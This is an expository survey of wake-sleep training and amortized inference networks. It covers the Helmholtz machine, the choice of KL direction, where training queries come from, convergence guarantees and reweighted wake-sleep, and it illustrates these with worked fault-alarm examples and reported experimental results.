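# Wake-sleep training and self-generated queries for inference networks

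## Generative models, inference networks and the questions used to train them

An inference network is a neural network that estimates hidden causes from observations, such as a disease from its symptoms or a machine fault from the alarm it sets off. It learns from practice questions. In wake-sleep training, a method from 1995, a second model generates these questions by producing imaginary observations along with their causes, while it is still learning to imitate the real data. This is convenient because each question comes with its answer, but a model that is still learning may generate the wrong questions. Researchers have since proposed other sources of questions, including real data and tasks that a language model writes for itself.

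### Generative models and posteriors

A generative model is a probability model of how observations are produced. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, give a simple example for sentences. The model first draws a category z from K possibilities, then draws each word from that category's distribution over the vocabulary. The data include the words x but not the category z, so z is called a latent variable. Together, the two steps define a joint probability, p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z), where p(z) is the prior (how common each cause is) and p(x | z) is the likelihood (how probable the observation is, given the cause).

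Running such a model forwards is easy. Inference runs the other way, from the observation back to the cause, and what it seeks is the posterior p(z | x), the probability of each cause given what one has observed. Bayes' rule gives it:

p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(z) p(x | z) over every possible z.

The running example is a machine that has a fault with probability 0.01. An alarm rings with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and with probability 0.05 if there is none. The fault is the latent variable and the alarm is the observation. A fault and a ringing alarm occur together with probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and a false alarm occurs with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. The alarm therefore rings with probability 0.0585, and the posterior probability of a fault given a ringing alarm is 0.009 / 0.0585 = 0.154. Most ringing alarms are false because faults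 are rare. When the alarm is silent, the probability of a fault drops to 0.001 / 0.9415, about 0.001.

### Why exact inference is usually out of reach

The denominator in the alarm example has two terms, but in realistic problems it has far too many to sum. Ishita Dasgupta's thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality*, gives the example of a doctor whose patient may have any combination of N conditions, which makes 2^N possible diagnoses. With thirty conditions, the sum for one patient has more than a billion terms. If the latent variables are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, and Kim and colleagues note that it generally cannot be computed exactly when the model contains neural networks, even in relatively simple cases.

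The usual solution is to approximate the posterior. Sampling methods draw many candidate causes and use their frequencies to estimate it. Variational methods pick a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and search for the member closest to the posterior. In their classical form, both methods start from scratch for each new observation. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call such algorithms memoryless because answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones.

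Amortized inference trains a single network q(z | x) that takes any observation x and returns an approximate posterior in one pass. *Amortised Learning by Wake-Sleep* (Wenliang, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes the purpose as avoiding a separate, computationally intensive optimization for each x. This moves the computation into training, so each later answer requires little. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a question-answering system named the Scientist AI, relies on amortization for this reason and adds that extra computation at run time can refine the network's first answer.

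The saving comes with a loss of accuracy. A separate optimization for each observation can find the best approximation for that observation, whereas a shared network has to produce all the approximations from the same parameters. The resulting loss is called the amortization gap, and it is wider when the network has too little capacity. However, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an over-expressive inference network generalizes worse, and that restricting it can keep both the network and the generative model from overfitting the training set. Inference networks are therefore limited partly by necessity and sometimes by design, so it matters what kinds of errors a limited network makes.

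### Two ways of being wrong

Training needs a measure of the distance between the network's answer q and the posterior p. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

- Forward KL, KL(p || q), is the average of log [p(z | x) / q(z | x)] over causes drawn from the posterior.
- Reverse KL, KL(q || p), is the average of log [q(z | x) / p(z | x)] over causes drawn from the network.

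Forward and reverse KL are both zero when q matches the posterior and positive otherwise. Forward KL becomes very large if q gives almost no probability to a cause that the posterior allows, while reverse KL becomes very large if q gives probability to causes that the posterior rules out.

Suppose the posterior has two equal peaks, at −3 and +3, each a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the network can only output a single Gaussian. The best approximation under forward KL has the same mean and variance as the whole posterior, so it is centered at 0 with standard deviation 3.16. The best approximation under reverse KL lies almost exactly on one of the peaks.

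| Network's answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: mean 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Narrow: mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

The wide answer covers both peaks, but its density is highest at 0, where it is about 28 times that of the posterior. The narrow answer matches one peak perfectly and omits the other, an error that forward KL penalises heavily and reverse KL hardly at all. Researchers call the two behaviours mode-covering and mode-seeking. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates the contrast with a one-peaked student model fitted to a two-peaked teacher, and *Bures-Wasserstein Importance-Weighted Evidence Lower Bound* (2026) describes how reverse KL often collapses onto the dominant peak. Posteriors with several peaks also occur in trained models. Wenliang and colleagues trained a model of handwritten digits with two latent variables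 and found that its true posteriors could be distorted or have several peaks, while the inference network could only return a Gaussian.

Which error is worse depends on what the answer is for. In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) trained networks with forward and reverse KL on a range of problems, including inferring the centres of two clusters of points. That posterior has two mirror-image peaks, since swapping the labels "first cluster" and "second cluster" changes nothing. With Gaussian answers, the forward-KL networks had a prediction error of about 2.4 to 2.5 and the reverse-KL networks about 0.5, against 5.0 for guessing from the prior. Forward KL presumably did worse because averaging over the two labellings pulls both centres towards the middle, where neither belongs. But its answers were closer to samples from the posterior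 itself (a squared distance of about 2.4 against 3.0), and closer still with a more flexible family of answers (1.2 to 1.8 against 3.0). Mittal and colleagues caution that these reference samples are only a crude guide to the true posterior. Still, the pattern makes sense, because both labellings predict the next point equally well and dropping a peak therefore does not hurt prediction, though it would be a serious error if the peaks represented two different diseases.

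The direction of the divergence also restricts where the training questions can come from. Forward KL requires causes drawn from the posterior, which nobody can compute. However, apart from a term that does not involve q, the forward KL averaged over observations is the average of −log q(z | x), with x drawn from p(x) and then z from p(z | x). Drawing z from the prior and then x from the likelihood gives pairs with the same distribution, and only requires running the generative model forwards. One then shows the network the observation and trains it to assign high probability to the cause. Changing the sampling order in this way is valid only if the observations come from the generative model. Reverse KL needs samples from q and the value of p(x, z), both of which are available for any x, so Mittal and colleagues could train with it on observations from any source.

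### When the choice of questions matters

A query is a question put to the inference network. Gershman and Goodman define it by the variables being asked about, the variables observed, and their observed values. "Is there a fault, given that the alarm is ringing?" is one query, and the same question with a silent alarm is another. The query distribution describes how often each query occurs, and it may differ between training and use. Amortized training minimizes the average divergence between q and the posterior, with each query weighted by its frequency in training.

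If the network had unlimited capacity, how the queries are weighted would not matter. It could answer each query without affecting its answers to the others, so its best answer to every query would be the exact posterior, and the average divergence would be zero under any weighting. This assumes that every query appears in training, that training runs to completion, and that the generative model is fixed, so that each query has one correct answer.

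A real network shares its parameters among queries, so improving one answer can worsen another. In an extreme version of the alarm example, the network must return the same probability of a fault whether or not the alarm rings. Under forward KL, its best answer is the average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each query occurs in training. If the queries come from the generative model, 94.15% of them involve a silent alarm and the network learns to return 0.01, which is the prior. If half the training queries involve a ringing alarm, the same network learns to return 0.077, even though the generative model is unchanged. A network that could give a separate answer to each query would return 0.154 for a ringing alarm and 0.001 for a silent one in both cases.

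Less contrived networks behave the same way. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) propose in *A theory of learning to infer* that people rely on an inference network of limited capacity, which becomes more accurate on common queries than on rare ones. In the simulations in Dasgupta's thesis, small networks inferred which of two urns a handful of coloured balls came from. A network with eight hidden units reproduced the exact posterior almost perfectly, but one with two did not distinguish strong evidence from very strong evidence. When 90% of its training queries were uninformative, with nearly equal numbers of each colour, the two-unit network did much worse, and the probability it gave each urn stayed between roughly 27% and 73% however lopsided the draw.

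A further experiment trained two groups of simulated networks on different queries. In the first group's queries, the prior was usually informative and the balls were not; in the second group's, the reverse was true. Both groups then took the same test. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, the first group gave the prior a weight of 0.80 and the balls 0.21, while the second gave them 0.29 and 0.71. The 201 human participants shifted in the same direction, but far less (0.88 and 0.70 in the first group, 0.78 and 0.92 in the second).

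A network with two hidden units is a toy example. A large network has far more capacity but also has to answer far more queries, so we have to test case by case whether limited capacity still matters. Mittal and colleagues provide one such test with modern networks, using data from a process that differed from the assumed model. A reverse-KL network with Gaussian answers had a prediction error of 0.155 after training on simulated data from the assumed model, and 0.066 after training on data from the process that generated the test data.

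### Where the questions can come from

Training queries have three main sources. Real observations match the inputs the network will receive in use, at least if future data resemble past data, but their hidden causes aren't recorded. Samples from the learned generative model include their causes, but are only as realistic as the model. A model can also generate its own tasks. For example, one language model can both write problems and learn to solve them. It can target problems of a chosen kind or difficulty, but the answers still have to be checked.

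Three points are in dispute. The first is whether training remains stable under drift, as changes to the generative model alter both the questions and their correct answers. The second is whether self-generated questions favour what is already easy, concentrating practice where the network needs it least. The third is whether the Scientist AI could learn to give trustworthy answers by training on questions it poses to itself.

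## The case for training on the model's own samples: the Helmholtz machine and wake-sleep

Inference networks would be easy to train if every observation came with a label naming its hidden causes, but most data have no such labels. Frey, Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *A simple algorithm that discovers efficient perceptual codes*, describe how a graphics program could supply them for a vision network. The program draws pictures from descriptions of scenes, so each picture comes with a correct description, and the vision network can train on these pairs. However, somebody has to supply the graphics program. Conversely, a vision network that can already describe real pictures can provide the pairs needed to train a graphics network. Wake-sleep starts with a poor graphics network and a poor vision network and trains each on the other's output, a step that Frey and colleagues call "the leap of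 faith".

The argument for training on the model's own samples concerns the sleep phase, which trains the inference network. Each training example, called a fantasy, consists of causes and an observation sampled together from the generative model. It is a correct example of how that model behaves, however bad the model is.

### The Helmholtz machine

Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995) introduced the algorithm in *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*, for a network they called a Helmholtz machine. Hermann von Helmholtz had proposed that perception relies on a generative model. The free energy, a quantity from physics used to analyze the algorithm, is also named after him.

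The machine consists of layers of binary units, each of which is on (1) or off (0). The bottom layer holds the observation, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, and the layers above it hold latent variables. Each unit adds up its inputs and then switches on at random, with a probability that depends on the total. For a unit with bias b that receives states s_u through connections of weight w_u, the rule is:

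P(on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ s_u w_u))

A total input of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 3 gives 0.95 and a total of −3 gives 0.05.

Two separate sets of connections link the layers. The generative weights run downwards. The top units switch on according to their biases alone, their states set the probabilities in the next layer, and so on until a pattern appears in the bottom layer. These weights define p(x, z). The recognition weights run upwards from the observation and make up the inference network q(z | x). In both directions, the units within a layer are independent given the states of the layer before. A single downward pass therefore produces a fantasy, and a single upward pass produces a set of causes for an observation. The earlier Boltzmann machine has connections that work in both directions. Dayan and Hinton point out in *Varieties of Helmholtz Machine* that its units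 must be resampled repeatedly, with no clear sign of when to stop.

The smallest Helmholtz machine, with one hidden unit for the fault and one visible unit for the alarm, can represent the alarm example from the previous section. A bias of −4.60 on the fault unit, a bias of −2.94 on the alarm unit and a generative weight of 5.14 between them reproduce the probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.9. A recognition bias of −6.85 and a recognition weight of 5.14 give the exact posterior.

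### One wake step and one sleep step

Both phases use the same learning rule, the delta rule. If a unit has probability p of being on and its target state is t, the derivative of the target's log probability with respect to an incoming weight is s(t − p), where s is the state of the unit sending the input. The rule changes the weight by a small multiple of this derivative to make the target more probable.

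In the wake phase, the machine receives a real observation and the recognition weights choose a state for every hidden unit. The algorithm then treats these states as if they were the true causes and adjusts the generative weights to make each layer more probable given the layer above:

Δw_kj = ε s_k (s_j − p_j)

Here unit k lies above unit j, p_j is the probability that the generative weights assign to unit j being on, and ε is the learning rate. In the sleep phase, the generative weights produce a fantasy from the top down, and the algorithm adjusts the recognition weights to make the hidden states of that fantasy more probable given the layer below:

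Δw_jk = ε s_j (s_k − q_k)

where q_k is the probability that the recognition weights assign to unit k being on.

In a worked example, the alarm machine starts with every weight and bias at 0, so every probability is 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. In the wake step, a real alarm rings. The recognition network picks a state for the fault unit at random, in this example "fault". The rule raises the generative weight and both generative biases by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 each. The model's probability of a fault is now 0.512, and its probability of an alarm given a fault is 0.525. In the sleep step, the model generates a fantasy, for example a ringing alarm without a fault. The recognition network's probability of a fault given a ringing alarm is still 0.5, so its weight and bias each change by 0.1 × 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.05, which lowers that probability to 0.475.

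The two steps had training targets of very different quality. In the wake step, the fault was the result of a coin flip, and the generative model learned from it anyway. In the sleep step, the absence of a fault was a fact about the fantasy. (Records of the alarm alone could never teach this machine that 1% of days bring a fault. They only determine how often the alarm rings, and many combinations of weights give 5.85%. What follows takes the generative model as given.)

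### Why the sleep phase has the right answers

The sleep phase reduces the average of −log q(z | x) over fantasies:

L(q) = E over p(x, z) of [−log q(z | x)]

As the previous section noted, the order of sampling makes no difference here, so we can treat z as a draw from the posterior. Now write −log q(z | x) as log [p(z | x) / q(z | x)] − log p(z | x) and average each part. The first part becomes the forward KL and the second becomes the entropy H of the posterior, which measures the uncertainty that remains about the cause once x is known:

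L(q) = E over p(x) of [KL(p(z | x) || q(z | x))] + E over p(x) of [H(p(z | x))]

The entropy term depends only on the generative model, so changing q does not affect it. Minimizing the sleep loss is therefore the same as minimizing the average forward KL, and q reaches the minimum only if it equals the posterior for every observation the model can produce.

In the alarm example, an average of 58.5 of every 1,000 fantasies contain a ringing alarm, 9 with a fault and 49.5 without. Each ringing alarm with a fault pushes the network's answer q up in proportion to 1 − q, and each one without a fault pushes it down in proportion to q. These pushes balance when 9(1 − q) = 49.5q, which gives q = 0.154. This is the fraction of ringing alarms that have a fault, and it matches the answer from Bayes' rule. A network that always answers 0.01, whether or not the alarm rings, has a sleep loss of 0.056 (in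 natural logarithms). The exact posterior has a loss of 0.033, which is the entropy term. As the formula predicts, the difference of 0.023 is the average forward KL of the constant answer.

The supply of fantasies is limited only by computing time, which helps when the interesting cases are rare. A thousand fantasies contain so few ringing alarms that an estimate based on them would typically be off by about 0.05, whereas a million reduce the error to about 0.0015. The method only runs the generative model forwards, so it also works with simulators whose likelihood nobody can write down. Because the gradient estimates are unbiased, the errors of individual fantasies cancel out over many steps. Training at real observations gives biased estimates, since it has to approximate the posterior samples by importance weighting.

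Dayan and Hinton tried an unbiased way to train the recognition weights on real observations using the reverse KL. As in reinforcement learning, their method treats each hidden state as an action and the resulting code length as a reward signal. It trains every recognition weight with a single noisy number that sums up everything in the layers above it, so they expected training to become very slow in large networks. Hinton and colleagues also worried about the noise. By comparison, the sleep phase gives every hidden unit its own target.

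However, the answers are correct only under the current generative model. If faults caused 30% of real alarms but the model still implied 15.4%, training on more fantasies would move the network's estimate closer to 15.4%.

### The experiments of the 1990s

The early experiments measured performance by code length. Imagine sending an observation to someone who has a copy of the generative model: first the hidden states, then the observation itself, coded using the model's predictions. An event of probability r costs −log₂ r bits, so good predictions make for short messages. There is also a saving when several sets of hidden states would serve equally well. Frey and colleagues give the example of an observation with probability 1/8 that has two equally good descriptions costing 4 bits each. The sender can use the choice between them to transmit one bit of some unrelated message, and the receiver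 can recover that bit, so the net cost is 3 bits, which is exactly −log₂(1/8). In general, the net cost is the free energy:

F(x) = −log p(x) + KL(q(z | x) || p(z | x))

A poor generative model makes the first term larger, and a poor inference network makes the second term larger.

Hinton and colleagues began with an artificial problem. A program drew 4 × 4 images by choosing horizontal or vertical at random and then deciding separately whether to include each bar of that orientation. They trained a machine with 16 visible units, eight hidden units above them and a single unit at the top on two million of these images. After training, the distribution of its fantasies was almost exactly right, with a divergence of 0.10 bits from the real images, and the penalty for the mismatch between the inference network and the posterior was only 0.08 bits. They required the generative weights into the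 image to be positive so that the solution would be easy to read. Without that constraint, the algorithm still found the correct distribution, but the solution was more complicated and used more hidden units.

The second test used handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, reduced to 8 × 8 black-and-white images. They trained one machine per digit on 700 examples each and assigned each new image to the digit whose machine gave it the shortest code. The error rate was 4.8%, against 6.7% for nearest-neighbour classification and at best 5.6% for a standard supervised network, even though they had tuned the supervised network on the test data. The ten machines needed 33.8 bits per image, including 3.3 bits to identify the machine used. The figure was 37.3 bits for a single larger machine trained on all the digits and 59.0 bits for a code based only on how often each pixel is on.

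On a larger version of the bars problem, the outcome depended heavily on the set-up. Frey and colleagues used noisy 16 × 16 images, in which each pixel outside the bars had a 25% chance of being on. They kept the weights into the image positive, started most hidden units with a strong tendency to be off, and used different learning rates in different layers. After a million iterations the code length reached the optimum of 170 bits, and each of the 32 possible bars had its own hidden unit. Without these three measures, the code length was still 190 bits after five million iterations, and the machine had failed to separate horizontal bars from vertical ones.

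In the most demanding test, Frey, Hinton and Dayan's *Does the Wake-sleep Algorithm Produce Good Density Estimators?* compared wake-sleep with six other methods on five synthetic data sets and two sets of digit images. Two of these methods fit the same kind of generative model without a recognition network. Gibbs sampling resamples the hidden units one at a time and approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough. The mean field method optimizes a separate factorized approximation for each observation. Two other methods use different models: a mixture model, which assumes that a single cause produces each observation, and a "fully visible" network, which has no hidden units and predicts each pixel directly from other pixels. The last two, the compression program gzip and a model that treats pixels as independent, did much worse than wake-sleep on every data set. The table gives code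 lengths on the test data, in bits, where lower is better.

| Data | Lower limit | Wake-sleep | Mean field | Gibbs | Mixture | Fully visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 20 components | 36.5 | 42.7 | 42.2 | 44.1 | 36.7 | 50.9 |
| Belief network, one hidden layer | 63.5 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 67.8 |
| Belief network, four hidden layers | unknown | 58.5 | 58.4 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 60.6 |
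| Random field, two hidden layers | 19.2 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 26.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Ten independent random fields | 36.8 | 38.6 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 49.6 | 38.2 |
| Single digits | unknown | 39.1 | 39.5 | not run | 37.5 | 35.9 |
| Pairs of digits | unknown | 80.4 | 80.7 | not run | 92.7 | 72.9 |

Gibbs sampling and mean field are useful comparisons because they fit the same type of model as wake-sleep and differ mainly in how they infer the hidden causes. Training on fantasies reduced accuracy very little. Wake-sleep was within 0.5 bits of mean field on every data set and at most 1.3 bits worse than Gibbs sampling, and it beat Gibbs sampling on three of the five data sets where both ran. It was also much faster, taking 2 to 8 hours on the synthetic data, compared with 68 to 89 for the mean field software and 131 to 251 for Gibbs sampling.

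The results were less impressive for modelling data. The fully visible network, which has no hidden causes to infer, did best on both sets of real images and trained about a hundred times faster. On data from a mixture, wake-sleep did not learn that only one cause is active at a time. The recognition network may have contributed to that failure but cannot fully explain it, because Gibbs sampling, which does not use a recognition network, did worse. Frey and colleagues concluded that on a new data set they would try the fully visible network and the mixture model before a Helmholtz machine or mean field.

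### The inventors' reservations

Hinton and colleagues noted in the original paper that the recognition weights should be good at finding the causes of real data, but the sleep phase trains them on fantasies, which look quite different early in learning. If all the weights start at 0, the first fantasies of a machine for 8 × 8 digit images are random static. In the later lecture course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues list this as one of the algorithm's flaws. They call it wasteful for the network to learn to invert the generative model in regions where there is no data. The problem should shrink as the generative model improves and its fantasies come to resemble the data. How fast that happens depends on the wake phase, which depends on the recognition network.

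Another reservation is that the two phases optimize different things. The wake phase exactly follows the gradient of the free energy with respect to the generative weights. To reduce the same free energy, the recognition weights would have to reduce the reverse KL on real observations, but the sleep phase reduces the forward KL on fantasies. For a single unit, the difference is negligible when the probabilities are moderate. If the posterior probability is 0.4 and the network outputs 0.5, the divergence is 0.029 bits in either direction. If the posterior probability is 0.01 and the network outputs 0.5, the forward KL is 0.92 bits and the reverse KL is 2.33 bits. Frey and colleagues report that the sleep phase almost always reduced the free energy in their simulations as long as the weights stayed small. Small weights were apparently not essential, since the successful 4 × 4 bars machine had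 a weight of 14.1, which is enough to take a unit from almost certainly off to almost certainly on. These simulations are evidence that the two phases work together, but they don't prove it.

The most serious limitation comes from the independence of the recognition units within a layer. In the lecture course's example, a house suddenly shakes, and it could have been hit by a truck or shaken by an earthquake. The two causes are unrelated beforehand, but once the house has shaken, learning that there was an earthquake makes the truck much less likely, an effect statisticians call explaining away. Dayan and Hinton work through a case where at least one of two causes is needed to produce the observation, and each has a prior probability of 0.1. The posterior probability is 0.47 for the first cause alone, 0.47 for the second alone and 0.05 for both together.

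A recognition network with independent units cannot represent "one or the other". The sleep phase trains it to match the probability of each cause separately, which is about 0.53. Sampling the two units independently then gives neither cause 22% of the time, although that combination is impossible, and both causes 28% of the time, although that combination is very unlikely. This is the averaging between peaks that the previous section described for forward KL. It matters more here because the wake phase trains the generative model on these samples. According to the lecture course, picking one of the two causes, as reverse KL does, would be much better.

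Dayan and Hinton suggest fixing this without changing the algorithm, by adding a "dangling" unit that only the recognition network uses. When the observation occurs, this unit switches on half the time, and its state determines which of the two causes the network infers. However, a large problem might need an unreasonable number of such units.

Hinton and colleagues gave another reason why the restriction need not make the method fail. The free energy includes the reverse KL between q and the posterior, so if two generative models explain the data equally well, the wake phase favours the one whose posterior is easier for the recognition network to match. The 0.08 bits in the bars experiment is consistent with this, since the machine had found a model with almost independent causes. But this preference also makes the generative model adapt to the recognition network's weaknesses, which is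 undesirable if the true causes explain each other away. *Flexible and accurate inference and learning for deep generative models* (2018) makes this criticism and adds that the restriction may prevent the algorithm from converging.

### A guarantee for a fixed generative model

If the generative model stays fixed, using the sleep phase alone is much better justified now than it was in 1995. McNamara, Loper and Regier (2025) prove in *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* that, under certain conditions, it converges to the best possible inference network. They compare this with maximizing the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the negative of the free energy. Most variational methods do that, and in general they can guarantee only a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

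The proof assumes that the network outputs the parameters η of an exponential-family distribution, such as a Gaussian or a biased coin. Then −log q(z) equals A(η) − η·T(z), plus a term without η, where T(z) is a fixed set of statistics of z and A(η) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A is convex (it curves upwards everywhere) because its second derivative is the variance of T. The other η term is linear, so the average of −log q(z) over any posterior, however many peaks it has, is also convex and has a single lowest point. For a ringing alarm, with η as the log-odds of a fault, the loss is log(1 + e^η) − 0.154η, and its only minimum is at η = −1.70, a probability of 0.154. Averaging over observations preserves convexity, so at most one function from observations to answers can be optimal.

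This does not guarantee that training reaches the optimal loss, because training changes the network's weights, and the loss is not bowl-shaped in the weights. McNamara and colleagues address this with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one observation alters the network's answers to others. In a very wide network, this kernel hardly changes during training, and the answers move almost as if gradient descent were adjusting them directly on the bowl-shaped loss. In the limit of infinite width, training gets within any chosen margin of the optimal loss in a finite time.

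The theorem assumes a network with one hidden layer, observations from a bounded region, and a kernel that is positive definite, which roughly means that training can move the answers to different observations independently. It also treats training as a continuous process that uses exact averages over the model's observations. Some of these assumptions seem to matter little in practice. In a small test problem, a network with 1,024 hidden units already behaved almost exactly like the idealized version. The theorem also requires the generative model to stay fixed, which is a more serious limitation because wake-sleep changes that model by design. McNamara and colleagues say the ELBO may be preferable when the generative model's parameters must also be learned, because it can fit both networks with a single objective.

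In one of their experiments, a network had to locate five cluster centres whose order along a line was known from the prior. Assigning the labels in the wrong order still fits the data well, which creates many local optima. Over 100 runs, training on samples from the model (forward-KL training) put the centres in the right order every time, while ELBO training did so two or three times. In another experiment, the task was to infer the angle by which a set of handwritten digits had been rotated. Zeros, ones and eights look much the same upside down, and an upside-down six resembles a nine. Likelihood-based training often got stuck at a wrong angle, depending on where it started, whereas forward-KL training always found the correct 260 degrees. On a version of this problem, the forward-KL network was closer to the true posterior than the ELBO-trained network even in reverse KL, the measure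 that ELBO training is meant to minimize. However, the test data in these experiments came from the generative model itself, which is the most favourable case for a network trained on that model's samples.

These results seem to conflict with those of Mittal and colleagues, who found that reverse KL gave better predictions, including on a clustering problem. The results probably differ because the posteriors do. In McNamara's clustering problem, only one ordering of the labels is right and training can get stuck on the others, so a loss without local optima helps. In Mittal's, both labellings are equally right, and the global optimum for a single Gaussian is a poor answer, so converging to it doesn't help. The pattern extends to Mittal's other problems. When the unknown was the mean of a Gaussian, which has a posterior with one peak, forward and reverse KL gave almost the same prediction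 error (102.8 and 102.5 with the same type of network). For a nonlinear regression with one input, where very different parameter settings can presumably fit the same data, the errors were 49.7 for forward KL and 0.42 for reverse KL. A more flexible family of approximations reduced the forward-KL error to 16.1, which suggests that the restriction to Gaussians was only part of the problem.

The largest current use of this kind of training is the prior-data fitted network, which makes predictions from tables of data. A researcher writes a program that generates artificial datasets, and the network trains on millions of them, learning to predict a missing label from the rest of the table. The program never changes, so the condition of a fixed generative model holds. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) shows that the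 loss exceeds its minimum by exactly the average forward KL. The same identity holds for the sleep phase, where the network predicts a hidden cause instead of a label.

They then measured how close such networks come to the exact answer. They replaced part of the generating program with a small neural network with random weights, so that long runs of a sampling algorithm could approximate the correct predictions. The trained network came very close, although the sampler remained slightly better. The visible errors occurred on datasets of sizes that had been rare in training. Some error remained even with an unlimited supply of examples. Networks trained separately on the same generating program still disagreed, even at larger sizes, and averaging their predictions consistently improved them. The theorem therefore describes these networks only approximately, because if training always reached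 a single global optimum, there would be no disagreement to average out.

Hülskamp and colleagues also distinguish this error from the network's error on real data. Part of the error on real data comes from the difference between the artificial and real datasets, and further training on artificial datasets does not remove that part. The generating program does not define a correct answer for real datasets that it could never produce.

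## The case for training on real observations: reweighted wake-sleep

The main objection to fantasies is that an inference network with limited capacity may spend it on inputs that it never meets in use. Real observations avoid this problem, but their causes are unknown. Bornschein and Bengio (2014), in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, proposed a way to estimate them. The inference network guesses several causes for each real observation, and the generative model determines how much each guess counts. (An older compromise, contrastive wake-sleep, builds its fantasies from the inferred causes of real observations.)

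### Weighting several guesses

In the original wake phase, the inference network makes one guess and the generative model learns from it as if it were true. Reweighted wake-sleep draws K guesses z_1, ..., z_K from q(z | x) and gives each an importance weight:

w_k = p(x, z_k) / q(z_k | x)

The numerator measures how well the guess and the observation fit the generative model. The denominator corrects for how often the network makes that guess. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x), because averaging p(x, z) / q(z | x) over draws from q gives the sum of p(x, z) over all causes. If q equals the posterior, every weight equals p(x), so one sample is enough.

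A training step at a real observation x then runs as follows:

1. Draw K causes from the inference network.
2. Compute their importance weights.
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all K, so that the normalized weights W_k add up to 1.
4. Update the generative model along Σ W_k ∇ log p(x, z_k).
5. Update the inference network along Σ W_k ∇ log q(z_k | x), or with the sleep phase on a fresh fantasy, or with both.

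The first option in step 5 is the wake update of the inference network. It reuses the samples and weights from the generative model's update, so it adds little computation. When K = 1, the only normalized weight is 1, so step 4 becomes the original wake phase.

Like the sleep phase, the wake update aims to reduce the forward KL, but it averages over real observations instead of ones the model generates. For each observation, the forward KL falls fastest along the average of ∇ log q(z | x) over causes drawn from the posterior. The update approximates that average using the weighted guesses.

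In the alarm example, suppose that a real alarm rings and an untrained network gives a fault probability of 0.5. The guess "fault" gets the weight 0.009 / 0.5 = 0.018, and "no fault" gets 0.0495 / 0.5 = 0.099. If K = 2 and the network draws one of each, the normalized weights are 0.154 and 0.846, which match the exact posterior. The update moves the network's log-odds of a fault in proportion to the weighted share of faults minus the network's current probability, here 0.154 − 0.5 = −0.346. Training on the exact posterior would give the same correction.

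However, half the time both guesses are the same. Each then has a normalized weight of 0.5, however good the guess is, and the correction is +0.5 if both guesses are faults and −0.5 if neither is. Averaged over all draws, the correction is −0.173, which has the right sign but is only half as large as it should be.

### How the weights fail

This shortfall comes from the normalization. The correct divisor is K times p(x), but p(x) is unknown, so the algorithm divides by the sum of the sampled weights, which depends on the same random draws as the numerator. Finke and Thiéry (*On importance-weighted autoencoders*, 2019) give the standard result that, if the weights are bounded, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/K and the random error in proportion to 1/√K. They also point out that the average wake update of q is exactly zero at K = 1. With a single guess, the network makes whatever it guessed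 more probable, and over many guesses these changes cancel.

The number of samples needed depends on how accurate the network already is. Suppose it gives a fault probability 0.01 when the alarm rings, and K = 10. There is a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) that none of the ten samples is a fault. All ten then have equal weight, and the update lowers the probability of a fault below 0.01, although the true probability is 0.154. In most of the remaining cases, exactly one sample is a fault. Its weight is 0.9, against 0.05 for each of the others, so it receives two thirds of the total and the update raises the probability of a fault sharply.

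The table shows the average wake update at a ringing alarm as a percentage of the correct one.

| Samples (K) | Network's answer is 0.5 | Network's answer is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 94% | 38% |
| 100 | 99% | 88% |

So the average update is in the right direction even for the poor network. The rare large upward pushes outweigh the many small downward ones, and the network would recover with enough training. But a worse network recovers more slowly, because it has to sample the right cause before that cause can receive a large weight. In a model with thousands of possible causes, it might never sample the right one.

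Fantasies do not have this weakness. Their answers do not depend on the inference network's current estimates, so the average sleep correction per ringing alarm always equals the correct one. The main reply to the case for real observations is that only the sleep phase provides correct answers when the inference network is poor.

Normalization can also hide the failure. The normalized weights add up to 1 even if every guess is bad, so the least bad guess gets most of the weight. The raw weights would reveal the failure because they are all tiny, but the update uses only the normalized ones.

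### The first results

Bornschein and Bengio tested their algorithm on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with every pixel either black or white. They reported the negative log-likelihood of the test images in natural logarithms. This measure is like the code lengths used in the 1990s, and lower is better. To compare ways of training q, they used a generative model with three layers of 10, 200 and 200 hidden units and K = 5.

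| Training of the inference network | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| None | 171.4 |
| Sleep phase only | 93.4 |
| Wake update only | 92.8 |
| Both | 91.9 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from training the inference network at all. The choice between sleep and wake changes the result by 0.6, which is small given that Bornschein and Bengio report an uncertainty of about ±0.4 for their main MNIST estimates. Using both was better than using either alone. They report that the combination generally did best with other architectures too, and they used it in the rest of their experiments.

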